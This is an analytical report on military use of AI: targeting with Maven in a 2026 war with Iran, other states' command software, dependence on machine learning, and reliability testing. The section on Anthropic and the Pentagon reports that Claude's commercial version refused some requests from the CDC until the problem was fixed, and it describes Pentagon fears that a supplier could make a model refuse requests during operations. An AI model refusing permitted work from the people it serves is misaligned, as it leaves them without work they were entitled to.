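Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, according to Newsbeast. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said it had about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). In March, the deputy defense secretary ordered officials to make Maven a programme of record, with an established place in the budget, by the end of that fiscal year.

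Many of Maven's users don't choose targets. The Marine Corps uses Maven for situation reports, and about 5,500 Marines used the platform in the month before an August 2026 training summit, Terrill reports. Since 1 October the Marines' licence has covered their whole service. Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data systems, Stanley told Defense One, and is spreading into logistics and budgeting. The Coast Guard included Maven in a plan that Harper reported in November. The number of users therefore measures how widely the military has adopted Maven, but is little evidence of how well it selects targets.

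Stanley says Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days, or about 340 a day. The Washington Institute cites reports of more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours, which would mean about 320 a day after that. Jessica Dorsey, a researcher at Utrecht University, says US forces hit about 2,000 targets in Iran in four days, while an earlier coalition took six months to hit that many Islamic State targets. But the Islamic State had far fewer military bases than Iran, whose bases American analysts had been listing for decades. According to Mail.ru, Dorsey acknowledges that planners may have chosen the Iranian targets long before the war.

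Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, made a stronger claim in an interview that Democracy Now! replayed. He said that planning about 1,000 targets for the 2003 Iraq war took 50 to 100 people six months, and that in Iran one person did the same work for twice as many targets in two weeks. His figures imply that each target in Iran took 1,200 to 2,400 times less labour. That is plausible only if he leaves out the analysts who had built the Iranian target lists over the years, and he has an interest in selling the product.

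Critics also sometimes read too much into strike counts. The time spent reviewing each target depends on how many teams there were and how much checking they had done before the war, and a daily strike count measures neither. Arquilla estimates that forces hit around 500 targets a day in the opening weeks, and calculates that this left just under three minutes to consider each one. The average for the full 38 days gives about four minutes. Both figures assume that one team handles targets one at a time, around the clock. Twenty teams working in parallel at the average pace would have almost 85 minutes for each target.

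### Does faster targeting bring success?

Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, argues that AI lets commanders decide faster than the enemy can react. The Washington Institute cites his statements that AI cut some processes from hours or days to seconds, and that US forces achieved their military objectives in under 40 days by degrading Iran's ability to threaten the region. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who leads Air Force Special Operations Command, says AI cut the time to get threat intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. This is some of the best evidence for the value of speed, because an aircraft can fly a long way towards a missile battery in 20 minutes.

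Speed also helps against targets that move. Suppose a launcher stays in one place for 30 minutes. If identifying it takes 20 minutes, approval takes 5 and the missile's flight takes 15, the missile arrives after the launcher has left. Cutting identification to two minutes reduces the total to 22, so the missile arrives in time. Fabian Hoffmann, a missile specialist cited by Newsbeast, thinks image recognition may explain the American success against Iranian launchers. Saving the same 18 minutes gains almost nothing against a fixed target such as a bunker.

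Faster target identification also does little to increase the number of strikes if something else limits them. If a headquarters can approve 600 targets a day but its aircraft can hit only 340, finding another 600 only lengthens the queue.

Steven Feldstein, a former US State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, objects more broadly that "leaders have conflated speed/scale with military victory" (quoted in O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). He argues that targeting systems produce as many potential high-value targets as possible but don't address whether striking them will bring strategic success. The two bridges illustrate this problem on a small scale, since a headquarters can report one destroyed on schedule while the enemy division keeps crossing the other.

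Events since the 38-day campaign give his argument considerable support. In late November, O'Connor reported that Iran was still striking US forces in the region and that the Strait of Hormuz was effectively blockaded. Cooper had told the White House and the Pentagon in July that US forces had mostly exhausted their list of targets, according to an Axios report that O'Connor cites. A faster headquarters runs out of targets sooner. A list of 15,000 lasts 44 days at 340 a day and 88 days at half that pace, and in either case the war continues if the other side hasn't given way.

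The best reply is that no targeting system, Maven included, could meet this standard. Presidents and their advisers choose a war's aims, and slower targeting wouldn't have improved their choice. Cooper claimed to have degraded Iran's forces, which is a more limited claim than victory. A fair test would compare the war with the same war fought using slower methods, in which more launchers might have escaped and more American aircrew might have died.

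This reply works well against Arquilla, who treats the outcome as a failure of air power "even AI-aided", but less well against Feldstein, who mainly criticizes leaders. Faster targeting can prolong a bad strategy if a president sees the strike count rising rapidly and concludes that the war is going well, even when every strike hits its intended target. It is hard to tell how much this happened in 2026, since leaders also misjudged wars long before they had Maven. Even the narrower claim about degrading Iran's forces needs better evidence than the number of targets struck, such as how many launchers Iran could still use each week and how quickly it repaired damaged sites.

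Stanley acknowledged part of the problem to Harper, saying that the Pentagon had previously underestimated how long wars would last, and that it was good at the tactical uses of data but not at connecting them to supply chains for a fight of 90 days or more. His office is now adding munitions and logistics data to Maven. That should help commanders work out how long they can keep striking, but it won't help them predict whether the strikes will make the other side give way.

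## AI in command and control outside the United States

Other governments publish much less about their command software than the United States, where auditors, weapons testers and budget papers reveal a good deal. China's armed forces have asked companies for thousands of AI-related products, Ukraine and Israel have used targeting software in war, and NATO has bought its own version of Maven. It is usually clear what these forces want from AI, but much harder to tell how well it works, because most performance claims come from the governments and manufacturers.

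| Force | What it wants AI to do | What it has in use | Who decides to strike | Main public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Find ships and submarines, combine data, advise commanders | Joint command centres and many satellites; use of AI unclear | Commanders and political commissars | Procurement notices, foreign assessments |
| India | Sort intelligence, speed up air defence | Linked air-defence networks | Air-defence commanders | Official accounts of the 2025 fighting |
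| Pakistan | Unclear | A data link between aircraft and radars | Air force commanders | Officials' accounts |
| Russia | Build a shared battle map | A mixture of military and commercial tools | Unit commanders | Ministry claims, soldiers' complaints |
| Ukraine | Spot vehicles in drone video | A shared battle map | Unit commanders | Wartime use, ministry figures |
| Israel | Propose buildings and people to attack | Target-recommendation systems | Officers who approve targets | Military statements, unnamed officers |
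| NATO | Combine intelligence, help with planning | A version of Maven | NATO commanders, within limits set by members | NATO and company announcements |
| Britain and France | Advise ships' crews, sort sensor data | Mostly trials and analysis tools | National commanders | Navy and manufacturer accounts |

### China's plans for "intelligentized" war

Chinese leaders describe the modernisation of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, in three overlapping stages: mechanization, informatization and intelligentization, according to *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a 2024 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Informatization means using networks and data to improve command and precision strikes. Intelligentization would add AI to analyse those data, so that commanders could decide faster.

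The PLA's core operating concept is Multi-Domain Precision Warfare. According to the Department of War's annual report to Congress, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), the PLA would connect its forces under a centralised command and use AI to find weak points in the American military system. The concept resembles the US plan for CJADC2, and both describe what the military aims to build. China's public goal for 2027 is to "accelerate" mechanisation, informatisation and intelligentisation (the military use of AI) together, which gives outsiders no standard for checking its progress.

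#### What the PLA has tried to buy

*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) is a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Some are for command software that would predict how world events will develop, match intelligence reports by location, or control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

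Many other PLA requests concern the sea. The PLA wants software that combines reports from different sensors to track ships, learns normal traffic patterns from AIS broadcasts and recognises submarines in sonar recordings. It has also asked for predictions of underwater temperature, since layers of warm and cold water bend sound and can hide a submarine.

The figure of 9,000 may overstate the PLA's effort. It includes requests for virtual reality, factory robots and data storage, but none for a major weapon system. Many requests have small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they are for prototypes. But the collection leaves out classified programmes. The requests are no longer online, and Probasco and colleagues don't cite them individually, so other researchers can't easily check their interpretation.

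Contract awards are somewhat better evidence, because they show that the PLA at least chose a supplier. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* covers 2,857 AI-related award notices from the same two years, which name 1,560 winning organisations. State-owned companies and research institutes with long-standing military ties still led among the winners. But a supplier can win a contract and deliver something that no unit uses. Probasco and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which requests produced working systems.

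#### Finding a moving ship

The Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, has a particularly demanding use for maritime data because it must know where an aircraft carrier is to hit it from long range. The Department of War estimates that Chinese strikes would probably be effective up to 1,500 to 2,000 nautical miles from the mainland. The Tribune's *Chinese military threat grows according to Pentagon report* covers the department's claim that the long-range DF-27 missile has an anti-ship version.

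The older the last sighting of a moving ship, the larger the area a missile has to search. If satellites pass an hour apart, a carrier sailing at 30 knots could be anywhere in about 9,700 square kilometres when the next one arrives. If they pass every ten minutes, the area is about 270 square kilometres, or 36 times smaller, without any improvement in the software.

Machine learning can shorten the delay between imaging a ship and recognising it. The Department of War reports that the PLA is fielding automated detection and tracking from low-orbit satellites and continuous imaging from geostationary orbit. A geostationary satellite can watch the same sea all day, but its altitude of about 36,000 kilometres limits the detail in its images. If each pixel covers 50 metres, a 330-metre carrier and a large tanker are both less than seven pixels long, which makes them hard to tell apart.

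China's growing satellite fleet matters at least as much as its algorithms, but the Pentagon's count of the fleet is confusing. The Pentagon's report lists more than 359 surveillance satellites in January 2024, 67 launches during that year, and a total of more than 500. Adding 67 to 359 gives only 426, so the two totals may use different definitions.

Jones, Heginbotham and Byman (2026), in *Peace Disease*, conclude that the PLA could have serious trouble with targets it hasn't planned for, which would include a moving aircraft carrier. They base this partly on interviews with military operators from the United States, Taiwan and other countries that face the PLA. The operators have watched the PLA at close range, but it has not fought a war in decades, so nobody has seen it handle such targets in combat.

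#### Who would be in charge

In PLA units, a military commander shares authority with a political commissar, an officer who represents the Communist Party. The China specialist Larry Wortzel thinks this may slow decisions made with AI (quoted in The Washington Times, 2025). Bresnick suggests in *China Bets Big on Military AI* that the PLA's centralised decision-making could also limit what it gains from decision-support systems.

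Probasco and colleagues write that the PLA sees AI command software as a way to compensate for officers whose judgement it doesn't trust. NBR's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* suggests that Chinese leaders may also use it to get around disloyal officers. A Chinese headquarters could then supervise its ships' captains with the kind of program that advises captains in the US Navy. People would still be in charge, but there would be fewer of them, and they would be further from the fighting.

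Software that depends on officers' reports can't easily correct for false ones. Jones and colleagues list falsified training certificates, invented maintenance records and false evaluations among the PLA's problems. If a brigade reports 20 working launchers but has only 12, a planning program that uses its records will produce a plan faster than a human staff would, but the plan will assign missions to eight launchers that can't fire.

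#### Doubts among Chinese authors

Chinese defence writers are often less confident about military AI than official slogans suggest. CSET analysed 59 Chinese-language journal articles from 2020 to 2022 and found that many of the writers feared the PLA was behind the US military. CSET's *Key Takeaways China's Military AI Roadblocks* lists their concerns about military data, high-end sensors, testing standards and keeping communications working in a major war. Some also warned that untrustworthy AI could kill civilians, fire on friendly forces, or start or escalate a war.

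These articles predate the current generation of language models, so some of their technical judgements are out of date, but better models don't remove the shortage of combat data. NBR still lists poor reliability and a lack of trustworthy data and skilled people as obstacles to AI in Chinese command systems. Yuan (2026), a policy brief mainly about nuclear forces, also discusses the PLA's difficulties in adopting AI.

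### India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025, and officials on both sides credited their networks with much of their success. The Indian Air Force's Integrated Air Command and Control System combines radar tracks into a single air picture. Akashteer, built by the state-owned company Bharat Electronics, does a similar job for the army's air-defence units, and the navy has its own network.

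The Indian government claimed in a statement that Akashteer had stopped every incoming projectile. This is hard to reconcile with the military's briefing on 10 May, in which officers acknowledged limited damage at several air bases. The government also calls the system fully automated, but this seems to refer to collecting and sharing tracks, since official descriptions say that air-defence units decide whether to engage.

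Pakistan claimed to have shot down several Indian fighters, and India later acknowledged losing some but did not say how many. Pakistani officials told reporters that a locally developed data link connected Chinese-made fighters with a Swedish-built radar aircraft. India's losses make it credible that Pakistan could detect and hit aircraft at long range, but they don't show how much the link contributed compared with the missiles or the pilots' tactics.

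Either side could have done what it describes without machine learning. Indian officers have said that they also used AI to sort intelligence, but they have not published error rates. The fighting provides even less evidence about naval networks, because the two fleets never fought each other. The Indian Navy sent a carrier group into the Arabian Sea and said that it kept the area under continuous surveillance.

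### Russia and Ukraine

Ukraine's Delta is a shared battle map that began as a volunteer project. Units add enemy positions from drones, satellites and informants, and other units can see them within moments. Ukraine's defence ministry says a related program for analysing drone video detects about 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week. The program may count a vehicle more than once if several drones film it or one drone films it on several days, so the number of distinct vehicles could be far lower.

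Delta's long use in a major war is better evidence than a trial, but it also shows how much such software depends on communications. Both armies jam radio links. When a drone loses its video link, the map receives nothing from it, and when a unit loses its internet connection, its map goes out of date. Many Ukrainian units connect through the Starlink satellite network. In July 2025, a fault in Starlink's software interrupted service along the front for about two and a half hours.

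Commanders still choose what to strike. Some Ukrainian drones can use image recognition to finish an attack if jamming cuts the link after the operator has selected a target. Communications are therefore less important at the end of an attack, but they matter as much as before while soldiers are looking for a target.

Russia had its own military command systems when it invaded Ukraine, but many units came to rely on commercial apps. When the Russian authorities blocked the chat service Discord in October 2024, Russian military bloggers complained because units had been using it to share drone video. The bloggers support the war and had little reason to invent a weakness. The defence ministry has since promoted a new battlefield system called Svod, but the claims about its AI come from the ministry itself.

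### Israel

The Israeli military has used two target-recommendation systems in Gaza. Gospel proposes buildings and other structures to attack, while Lavender estimates how likely a person is to belong to an armed group. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that his staff used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza and that a machine had since produced 100 a day. That is 730 times the old rate, but the figures don't show how many of the targets were correct.

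Most public detail about Lavender comes from unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, who told journalists in 2024 that it had at one stage marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. The Israeli military denies using AI to identify militants. It describes Lavender as a database that helps analysts cross-check intelligence, and says officers must examine each target themselves. The intelligence officers' accounts are detailed and several agree, but nobody outside the military has been able to compare the system's recommendations with reliable records of who the people were.

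### NATO, Britain and France

NATO bought a version of Maven from Palantir in March 2025 for Allied Command Operations, the headquarters responsible for its military operations. NATO said the purchase took six months from when the requirements were set. Its commanders can use the software to combine intelligence and to plan, but member states still decide which forces and how much of their intelligence to give them. The speed of the purchase is well documented, but the claims that the software improves decisions come from NATO and Palantir, and neither has published a comparison with the older methods.

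Britain's Royal Navy has tested AI that helps warship crews rank threats and choose weapons. In a 2021 exercise off Scotland, it tried Startle, which alerts operators to possible threats, and Sycoiea, which recommends weapons against them. The navy reported that the programs helped crews respond faster to test missiles. The trial was weak evidence about false alarms in routine operations, because the crews knew that missiles were coming and the navy's public account gave no error rates.

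The French Navy has worked with the French company Preligens, now part of Safran, on software that searches long underwater recordings for the sounds of ships. This is one of the easier uses of AI to check, because analysts can replay the original sound of each passage the software marks. As with Maven's images, though, checking those passages won't reveal what the software missed.

### Do rivals' programmes force each state to adopt AI?

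Probasco and colleagues end their study of Chinese procurement by urging US military leaders to "stay ahead in responsible AI adoption". Such advice is based on three premises: AI gives a real advantage in command, rivals will adopt it whatever one's own country does, and falling behind would be more dangerous than fielding imperfect software. If all three are true, even a government that would prefer nobody to have these systems should adopt them.

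Whether a state should adopt AI early depends on how likely its rival is to have a working system. Suppose a state gains 4 points from leading, loses 10 from trailing, and loses 6 from errors caused by hasty adoption. If the rival has a working system, adopting loses 6 points and waiting loses 10. If the rival has nothing, adopting loses a net 2 points and waiting loses none. The state should therefore adopt only if it thinks the chance that its rival has a working system is above one in three. A state that puts the chance at 60% when it is really 20% will adopt when it should have waited. If two rivals both make this mistake, each loses 6 points, when both could have waited and lost nothing.

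States show signs of overestimating each other. Jones and colleagues argue that analyses of the PLA "overwhelmingly focus on improvements and strengths", while many of the Chinese authors that CSET studied worried about American superiority. Procurement notices can add to these fears on both sides. For example, a Chinese analyst could read the US Navy's request for AI planning tools, which was only market research, as proof of a coming capability.

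Analysts can also underestimate the PLA. CNAS's *How AI is changing warfare* (2024) quotes the analyst Jacob Stokes as saying that none of the PLA's weapons then appeared to have meaningful autonomy from AI. That was a reasonable reading of the evidence in July 2024, but secret programmes might already have made it wrong, and the PLA has had two more years of procurement since. The PLA also doesn't have to develop everything itself. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) reports that Chinese researchers have used OpenAI and Anthropic models to help train AI for defence.

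China, Ukraine, Israel and NATO are plainly buying or using AI for command, and none of them seems to be waiting for the others to stop. There is much less public evidence that AI improves the outcome of battles, since most of the published figures count targets or minutes saved. NATO's six-month purchase suggests that an ally of the leading country can catch up on software fairly quickly. Collecting good data and training staff would take longer, and a state without such an ally might have no supplier.

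Even if all three premises are true, they don't show that a state should copy its rival's system. Probasco and colleagues' first recommendation in response to China's maritime sensing is to invest in deception, counter-sensing and more resilient forces. McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, cite the procurement evidence to argue for tighter limits on chip sales. If the PLA learns to find carriers by satellite, the US Navy may gain more from decoys that fool the satellites than from a faster targeting program of its own.

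## What it means to depend on machine learning

A force that adopts machine learning has to consider how well it could fight without it. On the public evidence, a US destroyer could still track, identify and shoot down a missile if every learned model on board failed, because older automation does that work. A headquarters such as Central Command would find and process targets much more slowly without such models. In either case, the effect of losing the tool depends on how much it adds and how much skill its users have lost since they began using it.

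### Using, relying and depending

A watch team uses an aid if it looks at the aid's output, and relies on the aid if it acts on that output without doing the work another way. It depends on the aid to the extent that the team would do worse without it. Sailors who accept a program's tracks all day, but practise tracking by hand every week and could take over within a minute, rely on the program without depending on it much.

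A simple measure of dependence is the share of present capability that a force, as it is now trained, would lose without the tool:

dependence = (capability with the tool − capability without it today) ÷ capability with the tool

Suppose a watch team could handle 25 tracks at once before an aid arrived and can handle 40 with it. Two years later the aid breaks down, and the team manages only 15. The team's dependence on the aid is (40 − 15) ÷ 40, or 62.5%. Of that, 37.5 percentage points are the improvement the aid brought and 25 are lost skill.

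Any useful tool creates some dependence, so the 37.5 points are no reason to reject the aid. The lost skill is more worrying, because the team now performs worse without the aid than it did before the aid arrived. It can still handle 12 nearby contacts unaided, but if there are 30, it leaves 15 unattended, whereas two years earlier it would have left 5.

Even after the crew has lost skill, the team handles more than 25 tracks on average as long as the aid works more than 40% of the time. But an enemy who can make the aid fail will do so during an attack, so its record over two quiet years is weak evidence of how often it will work when the crew most needs it.

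A navy could measure its dependence on machine learning by switching off a machine-learning aid during an exercise and counting the tasks the crew can still do. No navy seems to have published such a test, so most of the evidence is indirect.

### Data links

Command software needs sensors to supply data and radio links to carry it, and an enemy can attack both without touching the software. Scanlon (2026) reported in Defense News that Iran had struck radars, satellite communications and aircraft on at least seven US bases around the Gulf since 28 February. Central Command said that by late March Iran was launching over 90% fewer missiles and drones than at the start of the war. The remaining attacks concentrated on radar sites, satellite terminals and refuelling aircraft. They also damaged an E-3 Sentry, which carries a large radar and directs other aircraft, at a base on 27 March.

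Kelly Grieco, a researcher at the Stimson Center, thinks Iran chose these targets because US air operations need them. Joe Costa, a former Pentagon official, adds that fixed ground equipment is much easier to hit than aircraft in flight. The strikes are good evidence that Iran thought the links were worth attacking, but weaker evidence that US command software depended on any one of them. American forces kept up a high rate of strikes, so they probably had other routes for their data. Losing a radar also hurts conventional tracking software as much as it does a learned classifier.

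A ship can lose its satellite link without being attacked. Babick points out that equipment breaks, satellites move out of view, and crews stop transmitting so that an enemy can't locate them. He therefore wants all shipboard AI to run on the ship's own computers, with no outside connection. This advice suits his employer's business, but his reasons apply whoever supplies the software.

Radio links matter even more for vessels without crews. In October 2026 the Theodore Roosevelt carrier strike group became the first to deploy with an uncrewed surface vessel, according to Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?* The Navy has not disclosed which vessel it is or what it carries. If the ship controlling such a vessel sank, another ship might take over, or the vessel could follow a fixed rule and sail to a meeting point. To continue its task alone, it would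 have to identify the ships around it. A 2023 article from the U.S. Naval Institute predicted that drones, including those at sea, would need more onboard processing and classification because enemies will attack their radio links. Preparing for lost links can therefore make a navy more dependent on machine learning.

### Computing power

The Pentagon needs secure computers to train and run models on secret data, and training a large model takes far more computing than running it once. James Mazol, the senior Pentagon research official, called computing one of the department's biggest challenges in September 2026, Harper reports. The Pentagon can't use commercial data centres to train models on classified data. It has asked Congress to fund a programme called AI Arsenal, under which contractors would run government-owned data centres. Mazol also wants computers in the most important regions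 and in containers close to the fighting. He had a reason to stress the shortage because he was asking for money, but the restriction on commercial data centres is a specific obstacle.

A shortage of computing power for running models causes delays. If a headquarters can analyse 1,000 images a minute and heavy fighting brings in 1,500, then after an hour 30,000 images are waiting, and each new one waits half an hour. A launcher that stays in one place for 30 minutes will have left by the time the software processes its image. Staff can move urgent images to the front of the queue, but they need another source of information to identify them.

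A shortage of computing power for training takes longer to do harm. Existing models keep running but gradually become outdated as the enemy changes its equipment and tactics.

### Current data

Suppose a classifier recognises 95% of an enemy's drones. If the enemy replaces 40% of them with a new type that the classifier recognises only half the time, the overall recognition rate falls to 77%, even though the software has not changed.

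The Navy's Data Edge Collection Kit is supposed to make models faster to correct by letting ships retrain them with data collected at sea. FedTech reports that John Phelan, then the Navy secretary, contrasted it with older systems that changed only when a programme redesigned them. A ship that could retrain its own models wouldn't need a working link to shore or the specialists there who worked out the Aegis updates during the Houthi attacks.

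However, one ship may see very few examples. If a crew retrains a classifier on a dozen drones from a single evening, the classifier may learn to recognize that evening's weather instead of the drones. Pooling data from many ships would help, but that again requires communications links. Each new version also needs testing, and a destroyer has fewer specialists and less time for this than a laboratory ashore. If ships retrain separately, their classifiers may also start to label the same contact differently.

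### Suppliers

A navy depends on companies for missiles and spare parts, but the supplier of a language model also trains it to carry out some requests and refuse others, and may set conditions on how the navy uses it. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, fell out over such conditions.

#### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The fullest account is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those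 two prohibitions.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate what AI makes possible in surveillance. He accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the company that its concerns were "understandable", but that no supplier would have a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. Otherwise, he would exclude the company as a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to do so.

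Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, with six months for the Pentagon to phase them out. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. The war with Iran began the next day, so US forces entered it with a model that their leaders had just banned. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered the department to remove the model from all its systems within 180 days, by 1 September.

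Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, set out the government's reasons in a four-page memo. He warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. He also wrote that Anthropic had demanded a role in approving operations. He later explained that Anthropic's leaders had said in a December meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to either restriction. Anthropic gave the court evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot alter or shut down a model after delivery, or see what military users ask it.

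Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had excluded it under two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism. She also found that one of the two laws covered sabotage by an adversary, so it did not apply to conditions Anthropic had stated openly. She added that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

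The federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on 25 September. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the second law is broader, covering the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product's design or operation. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks could count as manipulation, whatever Anthropic's motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law doesn't extend to "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

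On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, arguing that the Pentagon had announced its decision first and found reasons afterwards (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse, saying the case raised no legal question of wide importance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' military work.

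The evidence in California makes it unlikely that a supplier could switch off a delivered model during a battle. The Pentagon's concern that a model might refuse requests has more support. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public-health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. The military version had fewer restrictions, and the Pentagon should catch many such refusals when it tests each new model before use. A supplier can also decline to provide the next version, which would give it little power over an operation already under way but considerable power over how the force performs a year later.

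In this case the customer, the Pentagon, ended the supply. Its six-month phase-out suggests that it didn't think it could replace Claude immediately. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported that the removal was still under way in late September, after the original deadline, although the lawsuits may have contributed to the delay. The Pentagon has published no comparison of its work before and after the change. If other models replaced Claude with little loss, the Pentagon depended more on language models in general than on Claude.

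#### The Pentagon's statement about xAI

A few months later the Pentagon told a court that it needed another supplier, Elon Musk's company xAI. The NAACP, a civil-rights organisation, is suing xAI because it says the gas turbines powering the company's data centres near Memphis lack the required permits. On 15 June 2026 the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case and filed a supporting statement by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief. According to Military Times' *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (2026), Stanley wrote that xAI's model Grok had helped US forces use more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets in the first four days of the war with Iran. He added that the Pentagon's ability to carry out its mission would suffer if xAI could not keep improving Grok.

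In October xAI itself told an appeals court that the military "relies on Grok for targeting operations", according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026). But Stanley did not explain what Grok contributed to the strikes, or how many targets US forces could have hit without it. His numbers show heavy use, which is weaker evidence of dependence. His warning was also about future versions of Grok, which xAI would be less able to train if the power plant closed. He was supporting one side of a lawsuit, so he had a reason to emphasise the military's need for Grok.

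Stanley counted Grok among only four models that support critical operations on the Secret and Top Secret networks, according to The Decoder's *DOJ invokes national security to defend xAI's unpermitted gas turbines*. If the four share the work equally, losing one would stop a quarter of it unless the other three could each take on a third more. A new supplier can't quickly join a secret network, although Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the department had many other suppliers. Vetting Anthropic for its Top Secret clearance took 18 months.

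### Practised skill

Babick also worries that sailors will lose the ability to work without AI. He compares this to satellite navigation, which weakened the fleet's skill at navigating by the stars within a generation, a loss the Navy is still trying to make up for. He offers no measurements of crews before and after they received an AI tool, but the analogy is reasonable. People stop practising a skill when a tool works well, so a more reliable aid may cause them to lose it faster.

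This problem is older than machine learning. Sailors once plotted large raids by hand, and a modern crew would struggle to do the same. A navy can reasonably accept the loss of a manual skill if the tool adds enough and rarely fails. Babick wants officers to decide whether to accept that loss before they install an AI tool, by asking which manual process would replace the tool if it failed and whether the crew has practised that process.

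Practice takes time from other work. Suppose the watch team in the example works one watch in ten without the aid, and this keeps its unaided capability at 22 tracks instead of 15. Dependence falls from 62.5% to 45%, but the team handles 1.8 fewer tracks on average. That loss seems small in peacetime, but Babick describes crews who already alternate six hours on watch with six hours off for weeks, and drills would leave them less time for maintenance and rest.

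Skill also helps only if the crew knows the aid has failed. The new watch on Gettysburg did not know that the identification equipment was malfunctioning, so it had no reason to switch to another method. Babick wants AI tools to fail "loudly enough" for the watch to notice. A broken link or a frozen screen is usually obvious, but a classifier that keeps producing wrong labels may appear to be working normally.

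### What would stop without machine learning

Warships have not relied on human cognition alone since the 1960s. Phelan may be right that the complexity of battle "exceeds human cognition alone", as FedTech quotes him. His remark comes close to the strong claim about dependence, that modern navies and missile forces can no longer fight without machine learning, but older programs also supplement human cognition. The table gives estimates of what would happen if every learned model disappeared and the older programs kept running.

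| Function | Without machine learning | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking contacts and sharing tracks | Continues | Conventional mathematics does the work |
| Identifying friendly aircraft | Continues | IFF uses coded radio replies |
| Ranking threats and firing defensive missiles | Continues | Ships use written rules and equations |
| Navigating and steering missiles | Continues | Missiles use standard navigation and fixed equations |
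| Recognising ships from a missile | Probably continues | Public descriptions fit stored templates, but makers don't confirm the method |
| Searching sonar recordings and ship movements | Slows | Operators can check fewer of them |
| Searching satellite and drone images | Slows greatly | Analysts would have to examine each image |
| Searching and summarising reports | Slows greatly | Staff would go back to reading and keyword searches |
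| Finishing a drone attack after the video link fails | Stops on drones that need learned image recognition | The operator can no longer see the target |

The strong claim is therefore wrong for most of a warship's self-defence. FedTech reports that in February 2026 the Navy was still only piloting AI tools for decision support, monitoring ships at sea and managing networks of sensors and weapons. Admiral Daryl Caudle, the chief of naval operations, said he was "not satisfied" with its progress. Classified programmes may be further ahead, and the war with Iran has since sped up adoption ashore, but neither gives much reason to think that Aegis would stop working without machine learning.

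The claim is more plausible for a headquarters. At five minutes an image, 200 analysts working eight hours a day would need nine or ten days to check one full set of satellite images of Iran. Many launchers would have moved by then. The delay would matter much less for fixed targets, because staff had listed many of them before the war.

Slower searching also doesn't reduce strikes by the same proportion. Suppose the headquarters that can approve 600 targets a day, while its aircraft can hit 340, could approve only 250 without machine learning. Target approval depends on machine learning for 58% of its output, but losing it would reduce strikes only from 340 to 250 a day, or by 26%. If the headquarters already has a long list of approved targets, strikes wouldn't fall until that list ran out.

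How much warships depend on machine learning could change. In his February Fighting Instructions, Caudle complained that treating AI as experimental had slowed its adoption, and he called on the Navy to build it into its core functions. The older programs would remain a fallback only while the Navy keeps them on its ships and crews know how to use them.

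## Reliability and what testing can show

A learned program that keeps giving wrong answers can be more dangerous than one that stops working, so a navy needs to know how often a program is wrong before relying on it. Testers can estimate this fairly well for image-sorting software by running it on thousands of recorded examples, but the estimate holds only for conditions like those in the recordings. Missiles and whole combat systems get so few realistic trials that even quite common faults can go unnoticed.

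### A good component in an unreliable system

Accuracy, the share of answers that are correct, can be misleading when threats are rare. If 2 of 1,000 contacts are hostile, a program that labels every contact harmless is 99.8% accurate but misses both threats.

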